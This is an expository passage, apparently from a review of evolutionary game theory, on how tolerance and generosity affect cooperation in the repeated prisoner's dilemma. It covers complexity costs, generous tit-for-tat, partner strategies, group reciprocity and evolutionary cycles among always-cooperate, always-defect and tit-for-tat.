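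Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, modelled the evolution itself with the replicator equation and reached a less favourable conclusion. Each automaton's payoff was its discounted game payoff minus a cost per state. Schlag proved that every automaton that is a Nash equilibrium must defect in the first round, which excludes both TFT and ALLC. ALLD was the only automaton that, on its own, could recover from every sufficiently small invasion.

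Tat-for-Tit fails because it has a "toothless" look-alike, which also defects once and then cooperates, but keeps cooperating even if the other player defects later. The look-alike also has two states, so it has the same complexity cost and can spread by drift until exploiters can invade. Complexity costs therefore break the tie between TFT and ALLC but do not prevent neutral invasion in general, because a strategy can lose the ability to retaliate without having fewer states.

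Schlag also found that a few exploiters can protect Tat-for-Tit. One such type defects in round two, when Tat-for-Tit first cooperates. It soon settles into cooperation with a partner that retaliates, but keeps defecting against one that does not. In the donation game with negligible costs, this type earns more than the residents only if the share of players that do not retaliate exceeds about 21 per cent at δ = 0.9, or 3 per cent at δ = 0.99. So while such exploiters are present, selection stops the look-alikes from becoming too common. Schlag showed that, for long enough games and small enough costs, Tat-for-Tit and a limited share of its look-alikes can then resist further small invasions. A further theorem rules out other cooperative automata, but it requires players to gain strictly more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, so it does not cover the donation game,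 where both gains equal c.

The results differ partly because the models rank complexity differently. In Volij's *In defense of DEFECT* (2001), complexity decides between two strategies as soon as they earn the same against the residents, before their payoffs against the newcomer count, and ALLD is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996) replaces Binmore and Samuelson's tie-breaking rule with a small positive cost of complexity and finds a wide range of cooperation levels instead of their single outcome. Van Veelen and García point out that these outcomes are only neutrally stable, so strategies that behave like the residents but do not retaliate against defection can still enter.

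All these automata execute their strategies perfectly, and Schlag suggests studying mistakes as an extension. With mistakes, TFT would sometimes use its defecting state. But this would hardly help TFT in long games, because using that state against other TFT players halves its payoff.

### Whether the costs are large enough to matter

An obvious objection is that remembering one move takes almost no effort, particularly for an animal or person who needs a memory anyway. The number of states is also a crude measure of effort, and Rubinstein calls it naive. There is some evidence that cognitive costs matter in evolution. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* cites work suggesting that the energy demands of large brains, weighed against their benefits for solving problems, may explain differences in brain size among primates. But this evidence concerns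 whole brains, so we can infer little from it about the extra cost of withholding help from one partner. If the same memory is useful in many kinds of interaction, it would be misleading to count its full cost against a single game.

Even a tiny advantage can matter in a large population. With k = 0.01, w = 0.1 and no mistakes, a single ALLC player among 99 TFT players has a 1.04 per cent chance of taking over, hardly more than the neutral 1 per cent. In a population of 10,000, the chance is about 0.077 per cent, almost eight times the neutral 0.01 per cent. As van Veelen and García emphasise, the process becomes neutral drift again as k approaches zero. In their simulations, the average level of cooperation rose as the cost per state fell from 0.1 to 0.001, and approached the level without costs. A negligible cost therefore weakens selection for ALLC but does not protect TFT against drift.

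Vigilance may also be worthwhile because it limits losses to defectors. If a share z of the population plays ALLD, ALLC loses c in every round against them, while TFT loses c only in the first. This saves TFT an average of δcz per round, so TFT earns more than ALLC if z exceeds k/(δc). The smaller k is, the fewer defectors this requires. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 11 per cent for k = 0.1, 1.1 per cent for k = 0.01 and 0.11 per cent for k = 0.001.

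However, TFT tends to remove the defectors who make it worthwhile. Unless mutation or immigration keeps supplying new defectors, their share falls below the threshold and ALLC regains its advantage.

Defectors do even less to offset the effect of mistakes when TFT is common. In very long games with rare errors, ALLC earns about 2y − z more per round than TFT, where y is the share of the population playing TFT and z is the share playing ALLD. If 60 per cent play TFT and almost everyone else plays ALLD, ALLC still earns about 0.8 more per round, because TFT players lose more by retaliating against each other after mistakes than ALLC players lose to defectors. Once TFT has fallen to 5 per cent, TFT earns more than ALLC if just over 10 per cent of the population defects.

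## Degrees of tolerance between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate

A continuous range of strategies lies between TFT and ALLC. A reactive strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after a defection. TFT is (1, 0), ALLC is (1, 1), ALLD is (0, 0), and GTFT is (1, q) with q between 0 and 1. A higher q restores cooperation faster after a mistake but gives a partner less reason to cooperate.

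### What the partner of a reactive player earns

Suppose that a reactive player's partner cooperates in a share s of the rounds of a very long game. The reactive player responds to these moves by cooperating with probability p, and to the partner's defections by cooperating with probability q. The reactive player therefore cooperates in ps + q(1 − s) of the rounds, which is the same as q + (p − q)s. Each time, the partner gains b. The partner also pays c in a share s of the rounds, so the partner's average payoff per round is

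bq + (b(p − q) − c)s

Any strategy the partner uses affects the partner's payoff only through s, how often it cooperates, so the timing of cooperation doesn't matter. If b(p − q) is greater than c, the payoff rises with s and the best reply is to cooperate in every round; if it is smaller, the best reply is to defect in every round. The threshold is p − q = c/b, or 0.2 in the running example.

If the partner cooperates once more, it loses c, but the chance that the reactive player will cooperate in the next round rises from q to p, which is worth b(p − q) to the partner.

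| q of a player with p = 1 | Partner always defects | Partner cooperates half the time | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 1 (ALLC) | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

At q = 0.8, the partner earns 4 a round whatever they do, so they neither gain nor lose by exploiting the player. Akin, in *The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls a strategy that fixes the other player's payoff an "equalizer". The equalizer's own payoff varies from 4 a round against a partner who always cooperates to −0.8 against one who always defects.

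### The limit on safe generosity

For GTFT, p is 1, so cooperation is the best reply as long as q is below 1 − c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, a player can overlook up to four defections in five. If c stays at 1, the limit rises with the benefit of cooperation, from 0.5 at b = 2 to 0.9 at b = 10.

The limit is lower in shorter games because the next round, when cooperation would be rewarded, is less likely to happen. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) gives conditions for games of any expected length. For GTFT in the donation game, these reduce to q < 1 − c/(δb). The limit is about 0.78 at δ = 0.9, 0.6 at δ = 0.5, and zero at δ = 0.2, where even TFT stops deterring defection.

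For the general prisoner's dilemma, the limit is the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a partner cooperates, and also cooperates with probability q after a partner defects. If q is too high, a partner can earn more by defecting some or all of the time than by always cooperating. In the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c to give the partner b, the limit on q is 1 − c/b for both a partner who always defects and one who alternates between cooperating and defecting. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the limit is 1/2 for constant defection and 1/3 for alternation, so alternation becomes profitable at a lower q. If q is 0.4, constant defection earns 2.6 a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but alternation earns 3.1.

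*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2018) traces this formula to the political scientist Per Molander and notes that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund rediscovered it in 1992. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) showed that some unconditional generosity could repair the damage that mistakes do to TFT without exposing a player to exploitation.

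This kind of safety means only that nobody gains by defecting against GTFT players. GTFT also has to do well when some defectors are already present. In a very long game, GTFT earns 4 against itself and −q against ALLD, while ALLD earns 5q against GTFT and nothing against itself. GTFT therefore earns more than ALLD only if its share of the population exceeds q/(4(1 − q)). This threshold is about 3 per cent for q = 0.1, 25 per cent for q = 0.5 and 58 per cent for q = 0.7. Close to the limit, at q = 0.79, it is 94 per cent, so a population of GTFT players is still at an equilibrium, but an influx of defectors making up little more than 6 per cent of the population could overturn cooperation.

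### Why selection raises tolerance and drift takes over

A reactive strategy cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates and with probability q after the other player defects, so a higher q means more tolerance. If players start by cooperating and never make mistakes, q does not affect their payoffs and changes only by random drift. When they do make mistakes, q affects payoffs because two players with the same strategy each cooperate in q/(1 − p + q) of the rounds in the long run. If p is 0.99, so that players fail to return cooperation once in a hundred times, this share is one half for q = 0.01 and about 97 per cent for q = 0.3.

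LaPorte and Nowak (2023) show in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* that a rare newcomer earns more than the residents by being more cooperative if the residents' p − q is above c/b, and by being less cooperative if it is below. A more cooperative newcomer is one that cooperates more often with its own kind than the residents do with each other. The next table applies the payoff formulas to residents with p = 0.99. More cooperative newcomers gain against them only if q is below 0.79, because p − q has to exceed 0.2.

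| Residents' q | Residents' payoff per round | Gain for a newcomer whose q is 0.1 higher | Gain for ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.42 | −1.95 |
| 0.1 | 3.64 | 0.11 | −3.14 |
| 0.3 | 3.87 | 0.01 | −2.37 |
| 0.7 | 3.94 | 0.0007 | −0.44 |
| 0.8 | 3.95 | −0.00006 | 0.05 |

The first small steps from TFT towards greater tolerance bring large gains because they end most of the retaliation that follows mistakes. The advantage of further tolerance shrinks by a factor of about 2,000 between q = 0.01 and q = 0.7, and in a population of ordinary size it is soon too small to matter. From then on, q rises or falls by chance. Crossing the limit changes little, because selection above it favours slightly less tolerant players just as weakly.

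ALLD's gain, by contrast, rises from only 0.05 at q = 0.8 to 0.54 at q = 0.9, where ALLD earns 4.5 and the residents earn 3.96. A population that has drifted well past the limit is therefore more likely to be invaded by defectors than to return gradually to a safe level of tolerance.

If mutations are large, selection can help take a population past the limit. Among residents with p = 0.99 and q = 0.3, a single ALLC player earns 3.95, while the residents earn 3.87. ALLC doesn't necessarily replace them, because once ALLC is common, a player of the old type earns slightly more (4.01 against 4.00) by occasionally failing to return cooperation. LaPorte and Nowak's extended model covers such cases by giving the newcomer a fixed chance of taking over.

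The outcome therefore depends on the size of mutations. LaPorte and Nowak note that if mutants differ only slightly from residents, populations never cross the line p − q = c/b. On the cooperative side, p and q both rise until p reaches 1, where selection on q stops. On the other side, both fall and the population ends up defecting.

LaPorte and Nowak's process instead draws each newcomer at random from all reactive strategies. The newcomer replaces the residents if it earns more against them than they earn among themselves, and occasionally regardless of payoffs. When the probability of these random replacements was one in 10,000 per newcomer, GTFT was the most successful strategy for c/b below 0.224, which narrowly includes the running example's value of 0.2.

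### Simulations in which GTFT replaced TFT

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 experiment started with 99 reactive strategies, each with randomly chosen values of p and q. They added an almost pure version of TFT by hand, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. All 100 strategies began with equal shares of the population, and those shares then changed according to the replicator equation. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

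According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, the strategies closest to ALLD did best at first and seemed about to eliminate all others. After some time, a strategy close to TFT began to spread and looked like the eventual winner. Much later it declined, and the strategy closest to GTFT with q = 1/3, exactly the generosity limit for these payoffs, drove out everything else.

The payoffs explain each phase. In a random sample, the probabilities of cooperating after cooperation (p) and after defection (q) both average about one half, so cooperating with a typical opponent brings no return, and defectors prosper. Once they have eliminated the players they could exploit, they earn only 1 a round from each other. Near-TFT earns 2.25 from its own kind and loses almost nothing to ALLD, so in a contest with ALLD alone it needs a share of only about 0.8 per cent to start growing. GTFT with q = 1/3 would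 need a third of the population. But GTFT earns 2.95 against near-TFT, well above the 2.25 that near-TFT players earn from each other. GTFT could therefore spread after near-TFT had displaced the defectors, though it could not have displaced them itself from a small share of the population.

The experiment shows how selection can produce generosity. Because no new strategies entered after the start, it did not test whether the final GTFT population could withstand further drift, and only a strategy in the initial sample could win.

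Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved a simplified version with only near-TFT, ALLD and a generous strategy with p = 1. In the donation game, some starting mixtures lead to a population of only generous players if q is at or below the limit. They conjecture that above the limit, generous players can survive only alongside both other strategies. With Axelrod's payoffs, the change is more gradual. For q somewhat above 1/3, the generous strategy can no longer displace near-TFT, but the two can coexist and still eliminate ALLD.

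In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund examined what happens when small numbers of other strategies keep arriving in populations that use simple strategies based on the last round. The level of cooperation often kept rising and falling, sometimes in regular cycles and sometimes chaotically, in which case tiny differences at the start led to quite different histories. Adding GTFT raised the overall level of cooperation and made long periods of steady cooperation possible, but didn't guarantee them.

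### Partner strategies

The generosity limit applies to players who look only at the other player's last move. Partner strategies, which are nice and sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium, are a broader category. Hilbe and colleagues add that if an opponent earns R against a partner, the partner must also earn R. Akin, who first characterised these strategies among those that remember only one round, calls them "good".

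Let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the probabilities of cooperating after CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. A player who always cooperates after CC and opens with cooperation is a partner in a very long donation game if

p₃ < (b/c)(1 − p₂) and p₄ < (b/c − 1)(1 − p₂)

With b = 5 and c = 1, p₃ must be less than 5(1 − p₂) and p₄ less than 4(1 − p₂). For GTFT, where p₃ = 1 and p₂ = p₄ = q, both conditions reduce to q < 0.8. WSLS is a partner because it never cooperates after CD, so the limits are 5 and 4, and probabilities cannot exceed 1. ALLC fails both conditions because p₂ = 1 makes both limits zero, while p₃ and p₄ are 1.

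Hilbe and colleagues describe ALLC as "submissive" because its players never earn more than their opponents. They also classify tit-for-two-tats as submissive, since an opponent who defects every second round earns 4.5 against it without provoking retaliation.

The conditions also allow a partner to be slow to retaliate if they are slow to forgive, so the chance of overlooking a defection is an incomplete measure of tolerance. A player with p₂ = 0.95, p₃ = 0.2 and p₄ = 0.1 overlooks 19 defections in 20 while cooperating, well above GTFT's limit. Once they retaliate, however, ten rounds pass on average before they cooperate again with someone who keeps defecting. ALLD therefore receives help in two thirds of the rounds and earns 3.33 per round, less than the 4 from mutual cooperation, so the strategy is a partner.

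A longer memory allows similar patience. Glynatsi and colleagues analysed players who count how often the other player defected in the last n rounds. Each defection they remember lowers the maximum probability with which they can safely cooperate by c/(nb). With a memory of five rounds, this maximum is 0.96 after one defection, 0.92 after two and 0.8 after five. Players with longer memories can therefore more often forgive isolated defections, which may be mistakes, but the maximum probability of cooperating with someone who always defects stays the same.

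Definitions differ slightly at the boundary, where q is exactly 1 − c/b. Glynatsi and colleagues count GTFT with this q as a partner, but Hilbe and colleagues do not. Akin treats it as a Nash equilibrium but not as "good", because an opponent can earn the full 4 while leaving the generous player with less.

Tolerance also determines how quickly partners recover from mistakes. When both players use GTFT, Akin's formula gives an expected recovery time of 1/q rounds after one of them defects. This is ten rounds for q = 0.1 and 1.25 at the limit.

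Being a partner protects a strategy from defectors but not from other cooperators. Akin proved that a good strategy is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy in the population sometimes defects after mutual cooperation. ALLC never does, so the theorem does not apply when ALLC is present. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin use a weaker standard, evolutionary robustness, which requires only that no newcomer's fixation probability exceed 1/N, the value for a neutral mutant in a population of size N. Hilbe and colleagues report that all partners meet this standard if the population is very large and the game never ends. Even then, ALLC can replace partners by neutral drift.

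In simulations, selection still favours partners under many conditions. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies dominate in large populations, replacing extortionate strategies that claim an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues introduced ten million random newcomers, one after another, into populations that began with only ALLD. Partners are a tiny fraction of all reactive strategies, but the populations spent far more time close to them than chance would predict, especially when cooperation was valuable, populations were large and mistakes were rare. Glynatsi and colleagues obtained a similar result for strategies with longer memories. In their example runs, the strategies that resisted the most newcomers answered cooperation with cooperation and kept their tolerance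 within the calculated limits.

### How many defectors a group can accept

In a group, a reciprocator can't withhold help from one defector without also withholding it from everyone else. Tolerance is then the number of defectors a reciprocator accepts before the reciprocator stops contributing. The least tolerant players stop as soon as anyone else does, and the most tolerant, unconditional cooperators, contribute even if nobody else does.

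In a six-member version of the running example, each contributor pays 1 and provides a total benefit of 5, shared equally among the other five members. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue as long as the number of other members who defected in the previous round doesn't exceed their tolerance. If all six contribute, each earns 4 per round. If five reciprocators tolerate one defector, the defector earns 5 per round and the others earn 3. But if a second member defects, the remaining four stop contributing. So a member has a reason to contribute only if cooperation would collapse without them.

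The next table shows what happens when groups form at random, everyone is either ALLD or a reciprocator with the same tolerance, and δ is 0.9. Reciprocators spread only if their starting share exceeds the value in the second column. They then either take over or settle into coexistence with defectors, whose share is in the third column.

| Defectors accepted in a group of six | Share of reciprocators needed to spread | Share of defectors that remains |
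|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 per cent | None |
| 1 | 33 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 2 | 21 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 3 | 15 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 4 | Cannot spread | 100 per cent |

Tolerant reciprocators can spread from a smaller share of the population because they don't need groups of only reciprocators, but they support more defectors once established. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) partly avoids this tradeoff because a player overlooks a defection with some probability, whereas reciprocators in these groups either always tolerate a given number of defectors or never do.

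Larger groups make the initial problem worse. For reciprocators who accept no defectors, the starting share is 2.8 per cent in pairs, the same as for TFT against ALLD. It rises to about 17 per cent in groups of three, 49 per cent in groups of six and 67 per cent in groups of ten. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied such strategies in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), and Molander analysed them later. According to Eriksson and Lindgren's *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics* (2006), the general conclusion of both is that cooperation is hard to obtain in groups of more than two. Stewart and Plotkin's results for groups are consistent with this. Hilbe and colleagues report that partner strategies make up a smaller part of the available strategies as groups grow, and a larger part as memories lengthen.

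Eriksson and Lindgren calculated the stable mixtures for groups of two to ten, using a game in which two cooperators each earn 1 and a defector earns 1.2 from a cooperator. As the groups became larger, average payoffs at equilibrium approached those of universal defection. They also describe Molander's earlier finding that, for some payoffs, a mixture of reciprocators with different tolerances, including unconditional cooperators, can keep defectors out. However, like TFT in pairs, this mixture is not evolutionarily stable.

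These calculations assume that the population has time to settle before the next mutant arrives. Eriksson and Lindgren dropped this assumption in their earlier *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma* and found substantially more cooperation for some payoffs. In one example, with groups of six and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, the population moved in cycles instead of remaining at the stable mixture of defectors with reciprocators who needed only two other contributors. Defectors became dominant, and the tolerant reciprocators then established themselves among them. Eventually, players who accepted no defectors began to spread, and defection almost disappeared. Cooperation then stayed high for a long time, while tolerance slowly drifted until defectors could return.

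The 2006 paper tested whether these cycles survive random fluctuations in who reproduces. With 100 million individuals, the cycles hardly changed, and with a million, their length became irregular. With 10,000, the population switched between irregular cycles and more stable mixtures of three or more strategies. Sven Van Segbroeck and colleagues also found cycles of cooperation and defection in *Emergence of fairness in repeated group interactions* (2012), where players differed in how many contributors they required. The threshold that evolution favoured, and so the degree of tolerance, depended on the dilemma the groups faced.

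## How tolerant invaders let defectors in

Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can drift into a population of tit-for-tat (TFT) players and then allow unconditional defectors (ALLD) to invade, which TFT alone would have resisted. García and van Veelen describe such indirect invasions as stepping-stone paths. Whether ALLD succeeds depends on how many TFT players remain when the defectors arrive.

### How many reciprocators keep defectors out

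Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, games are very long, and a share y of the population plays TFT while everyone else plays ALLC. Everyone then earns b − c per round. A single defector earns b per round from each ALLC player but nothing from TFT players after the first round, so it averages b(1 − y) per round. It does better than the residents if b(1 − y) > b − c, or equivalently y < c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the defector does better when fewer than 20 per cent of the players are reciprocators.

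In shorter games the first round matters more. Over m expected rounds, a defector earns bm from an ALLC player and b from a TFT player, while the residents earn (b − c)m. Defection then pays if

y < cm/(b(m − 1))

This threshold is about 22 per cent for ten rounds, 25 per cent for five and 40 per cent for two.

For very long games, the threshold is equivalent to the generosity limit. A defector's income depends on how often its partners overlook defection on average, so it earns the same whether every player overlooks 80 per cent of defections or 80 per cent of players overlook all of them. Newcomers who play GTFT with q = 0.5 could therefore replace TFT completely without making defection profitable.

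### What happens after defectors arrive

Defectors who can enter don't necessarily take over. In a ten-round game against a defector, an ALLC player loses 10 points and a TFT player loses only 1, so TFT becomes more common relative to ALLC as defectors spread.

Two thresholds in TFT's share determine the outcome. ALLD earns more than ALLC whenever TFT's share is below 22 per cent, regardless of the share of defectors. TFT's payoff minus the population average is x(36y − 1), where x is the share of defectors and y is TFT's share. While any defectors are present, TFT's share therefore grows if it is above 1/36, or 2.8 per cent, and shrinks if it is below. The same threshold applies when TFT competes with ALLD alone.

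The next table follows the replicator equation from the moment when a negligible number of defectors enters a mixture of ALLC and TFT.

| TFT's share when defectors arrive | Highest share that defectors reach | TFT's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 43 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 88 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 100 per cent | None |

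In the first three cases, the defectors eventually run out of ALLC players to exploit and disappear, leaving more reciprocators than before. Defection becomes permanent only if drift has almost eliminated TFT. Small populations are less protected than this, because 5 per cent of 100 players is only five, and chance could remove them before the defectors disappear.

The lower threshold approaches zero as games get longer. Consistent with this, *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that in infinitely long games without mistakes, mutation or complexity costs, almost every starting mixture ends with only TFT and ALLC. But if TFT has even a small complexity cost, ALLD takes over in the long run. Selection replaces TFT with ALLC, and TFT can't recover from very small numbers because it earns less than ALLD among defectors.

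### How often drift opens the way

A neutral mutant's descendants reach k players with probability 1/k. One ALLC mutant in 78 therefore reduces TFT from 100 players to 22, the point at which defection becomes advantageous in ten-round games. One in 98 reduces TFT to two players, few enough for defectors to take over permanently. The two chances are similar because a lineage that has reached 78 players has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 98.

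The rate of such crossings, like the rate of complete takeovers, hardly depends on population size. If u is the share of births that turn TFT into ALLC, and s is the share of the population that ALLC has to reach, about u/s mutants succeed per generation. If u is one in ten million and s is 0.78, a crossing happens about once in 7.8 million generations, whether the population has 100 members or 1,000.

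The calculation assumes that anyone's offspring can replace anyone else and that ALLC and TFT earn the same payoff. Mistakes, or a payoff penalty for TFT's complexity, would give ALLC an advantage and make it spread faster. Defectors would slow its spread, so defectors that keep appearing but fail to take hold can help to preserve the reciprocators.

Mutants must also be rare enough for one lineage to take over or die out before the next appears. A successful lineage takes about N generations to spread through the population, during which about N²u further mutants arise, so N²u must be well below one. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the direction of mutation. If TFT mutates into ALLC but never the reverse, TFT's share falls to the 22 per cent threshold even in an infinite population. This takes about 1.5/u generations, roughly twice the average wait when mutants are rare. If mutations in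 both directions are equally common, they keep the two strategies near equal shares, and TFT's share in a very large population would hardly ever fall to the threshold.

A defector also has to appear while the population is vulnerable. Once ALLC reaches 78 players out of 100, it spends about 19 generations on average at or above that number before it takes over or dies out. If mutation is very rare, a defector is unlikely to appear in that time. But ALLC takes over in 78 per cent of these cases, and the population then remains vulnerable until the next mutant appears.

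### The full cycle in a finite population

The cycle has one more step, from ALLD back to TFT. The next table shows each newcomer's chance of taking over a population of 100 that plays ten-round games without mistakes, under the Moran process with selection intensity w = 0.01. A neutral newcomer's chance is 1 per cent.

| Residents | Newcomer | Chance of taking over | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 3.9 per cent | Chance at first, then selection |
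| TFT | ALLC | 1 per cent | Chance alone |
| ALLC | ALLD | 7.4 per cent | Selection |
| ALLC | TFT | 1 per cent | Chance alone |
| TFT | ALLD | Less than one in ten million | Selection opposes the newcomer |

A lone cooperator is at a disadvantage among defectors, and Nowak and colleagues use the term "invasion barrier" for the number of cooperators needed to overcome it. Here selection favours TFT once there are four TFT players, and random births and deaths can produce that many in a small population.

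Once everyone plays TFT, almost every defector fails to spread, and only neutral drift towards ALLC can undermine cooperation. Defectors can then replace ALLC players by selection, or TFT can replace them by drift. With these numbers, ALLD replaces ALLC in 88 per cent of cases, and TFT replaces it in the rest.

If mutants of each type arrive equally often, an ALLD population receives about 26 TFT mutants on average before one takes over, while a TFT population receives 100 ALLC mutants before one does. TFT therefore lasts much longer than ALLD, although it is only one stage of the cycle. The next table gives the share of time that each strategy holds the whole population, assuming that one strategy always takes over before the next mutant arrives.

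| Population size | TFT | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 per cent | 17 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 89 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10,000 | 86 per cent | 14 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 100,000 | Under 0.1 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent |

A larger population at first helps TFT relative to a neutral mutant, whose chance of taking over falls in proportion to 1/N. But selection opposes TFT until it reaches a fixed share of the population, about 2.8%. That is about 28 players in a population of 1,000 and 2,800 in a population of 100,000, and 2,800 are extremely unlikely to accumulate by chance while selection opposes them. A population that large therefore stays at ALLD almost indefinitely.

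### The 2005 model and its successor

In 1991, Peyton Young and Dean Foster studied ALLC, ALLD and TFT under continual small random shocks. They argued that TFT can establish cooperation in the short run but that drift towards ALLC makes it unstable in the long run. However, in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found that finite populations with the same three strategies cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, but the time average could be concentrated entirely on TFT. This was surprising because ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, the only strategy that earned more against itself than any rival earned against it.

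*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) reproduces the 2005 set-up. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, games last ten rounds, TFT incurs a complexity cost once per game, and each strategy is equally likely to mutate into either of the others. Defection is more tempting here than in the donation game. A defector earns 50 from an ALLC player and 14 from a TFT player, while two ALLC players earn 30 each, so defectors outscore ALLC players once TFT's share falls below 56 per cent.

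With the complexity cost of 0.8 that Bladon and colleagues use, TFT earns 29.2 against itself, while ALLC earns 30 against TFT. The cost also raises the share of the population that TFT needs to spread against ALLD from about 5 to about 10 per cent, so it hurts cooperation at two steps of the cycle. But it applies only once per game, so it matters less as games get longer. Over 1,000 rounds, it would reduce a payoff of 3,000 by only 0.8.

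*Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) proved a conjecture from the 2005 paper about when TFT prevails. Its theorems cover the Moran process and several models of imitation in which at most one player changes strategy at a time and better strategies are more likely to gain players. Fudenberg and Imhof included no complexity cost or mistakes, assumed mutation was extremely rare, and allowed WSLS as a fourth strategy.

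If the number of rounds is fixed and the population keeps growing, ALLD eventually prevails. With infinitely many rounds, TFT loses nothing on average to ALLD. Its chance of taking over an ALLD population of size N then falls only as 1/√N, while the chance that ALLC takes over a TFT population falls faster, as 1/N. As N grows, the population therefore spends a shrinking share of the time in ALLD and almost all of it with everyone playing TFT or everyone playing WSLS.

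If 2R > T + P, which holds for b = 5 and c = 1, the share of time the population spends in TFT approaches two thirds, and the share in WSLS approaches one third. A WSLS population can drift directly to TFT, or to ALLC and then through ALLD to TFT. Only one of the two drifts away from TFT leads to WSLS, so moves from WSLS to TFT are twice as likely as the reverse.

Fudenberg and Imhof connected the two results by proving that a population of intermediate size behaves almost as if games were infinite, provided that they are long enough. In the donation game, TFT must exceed c/((b − c)(m − 1)) of the population to do better than ALLD. This threshold falls from 2.8 per cent for ten rounds to 0.25 per cent for 100, so longer games let TFT win in larger populations. The time average on TFT in these models therefore depends on the order of the limits, since ALLD wins at any fixed game length if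 the population is large enough, while reciprocators win in any fixed population that isn't too small if games are long enough.

### Why mistakes end the cycle at defection

In their 2007 paper, Imhof and colleagues again considered ALLC, ALLD and TFT with very rare mutation, but with infinitely long games in which players sometimes made mistakes. Large populations spent almost all their time at ALLD. Fudenberg and Imhof found the opposite in infinitely long games without mistakes, so mistakes must account for the difference.

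In a population of TFT players, ALLC earns twice as much as TFT because TFT players retaliate against each other after mistakes. ALLC's chance of taking over therefore stays above a fixed level as the population grows, whereas a neutral mutant's chance would fall towards zero. With mistakes, cooperation based on TFT also does not last longer in larger populations.

Mistakes also restore a barrier against TFT, even in games that never end. If each move goes wrong with a small probability ε, defectors sometimes cooperate by accident. A TFT player then cooperates in return, which lowers its payoff by 1, whereas another defector keeps defecting. TFT therefore earns ε less per round against ALLD than ALLD earns against itself, and it must make up about ε/2 of the population before selection favours it. With one mistake in 100 moves, this threshold is only 0.5 per cent, but the chance that TFT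 takes over still falls exponentially with population size.

In a sufficiently large population, ALLD would prevail with either effect alone. If mistakes only helped ALLC, the population would still leave TFT quickly and would stay at ALLD longer as N grew. If mistakes only restored the barrier, the outcome would match that of error-free games of fixed length.

The first effect matters even in small populations. The next table compares very long games with and without rare mistakes for 100 players, using b = 5, c = 1, w = 0.1 and payoffs per round. Mistakes are so rare that the barrier is negligible.

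| | TFT | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 77 per cent of the time | 14 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Rare mistakes | 15 per cent of the time | 58 per cent | 27 per cent |

Most of this change comes from ALLC's chance of replacing TFT, which rises from 1 to 14 per cent. TFT's chance of replacing ALLD falls from 5.0 to 3.6 per cent, because TFT players earn only half as much from each other.

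*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same sequence for a population of 100 players who make mistakes. A lone TFT player has a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over from ALLD, hardly more than a neutral mutant's. ALLC then replaces TFT easily. ALLD can exploit and replace ALLC, and so can anti-tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the other player has defected.

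The 2007 result applies only to these three strategies. Adding WSLS, which can exploit ALLC, allows cooperation to prevail if b/c is high enough.

### Cycles when mutation never stops

When mutation is common, several strategies coexist and their shares change continuously. The population can then approach a limit cycle, a repeating loop that nearby populations also approach. A general theorem rules out limit cycles for three strategies under the replicator equation without mutation. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that mutation makes them possible for ALLC, ALLD and TFT when TFT has a complexity cost.

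Mutation in the model runs in one direction at a time. If some offspring of TFT players become ALLC players, high costs and frequent mutation lead to a population made up entirely of ALLD players. For other combinations of cost and mutation rate, populations that start close enough to all ALLD approach that state, while the rest approach a stable cycle. For still others, the cycle shrinks to a stable mixture in which many players cooperate. All six possible one-way mutations can produce such cycles, even those that don't add TFT players to a defecting population. The cycle always runs from ALLD towards TFT, then ALLC, and back towards ALLD.

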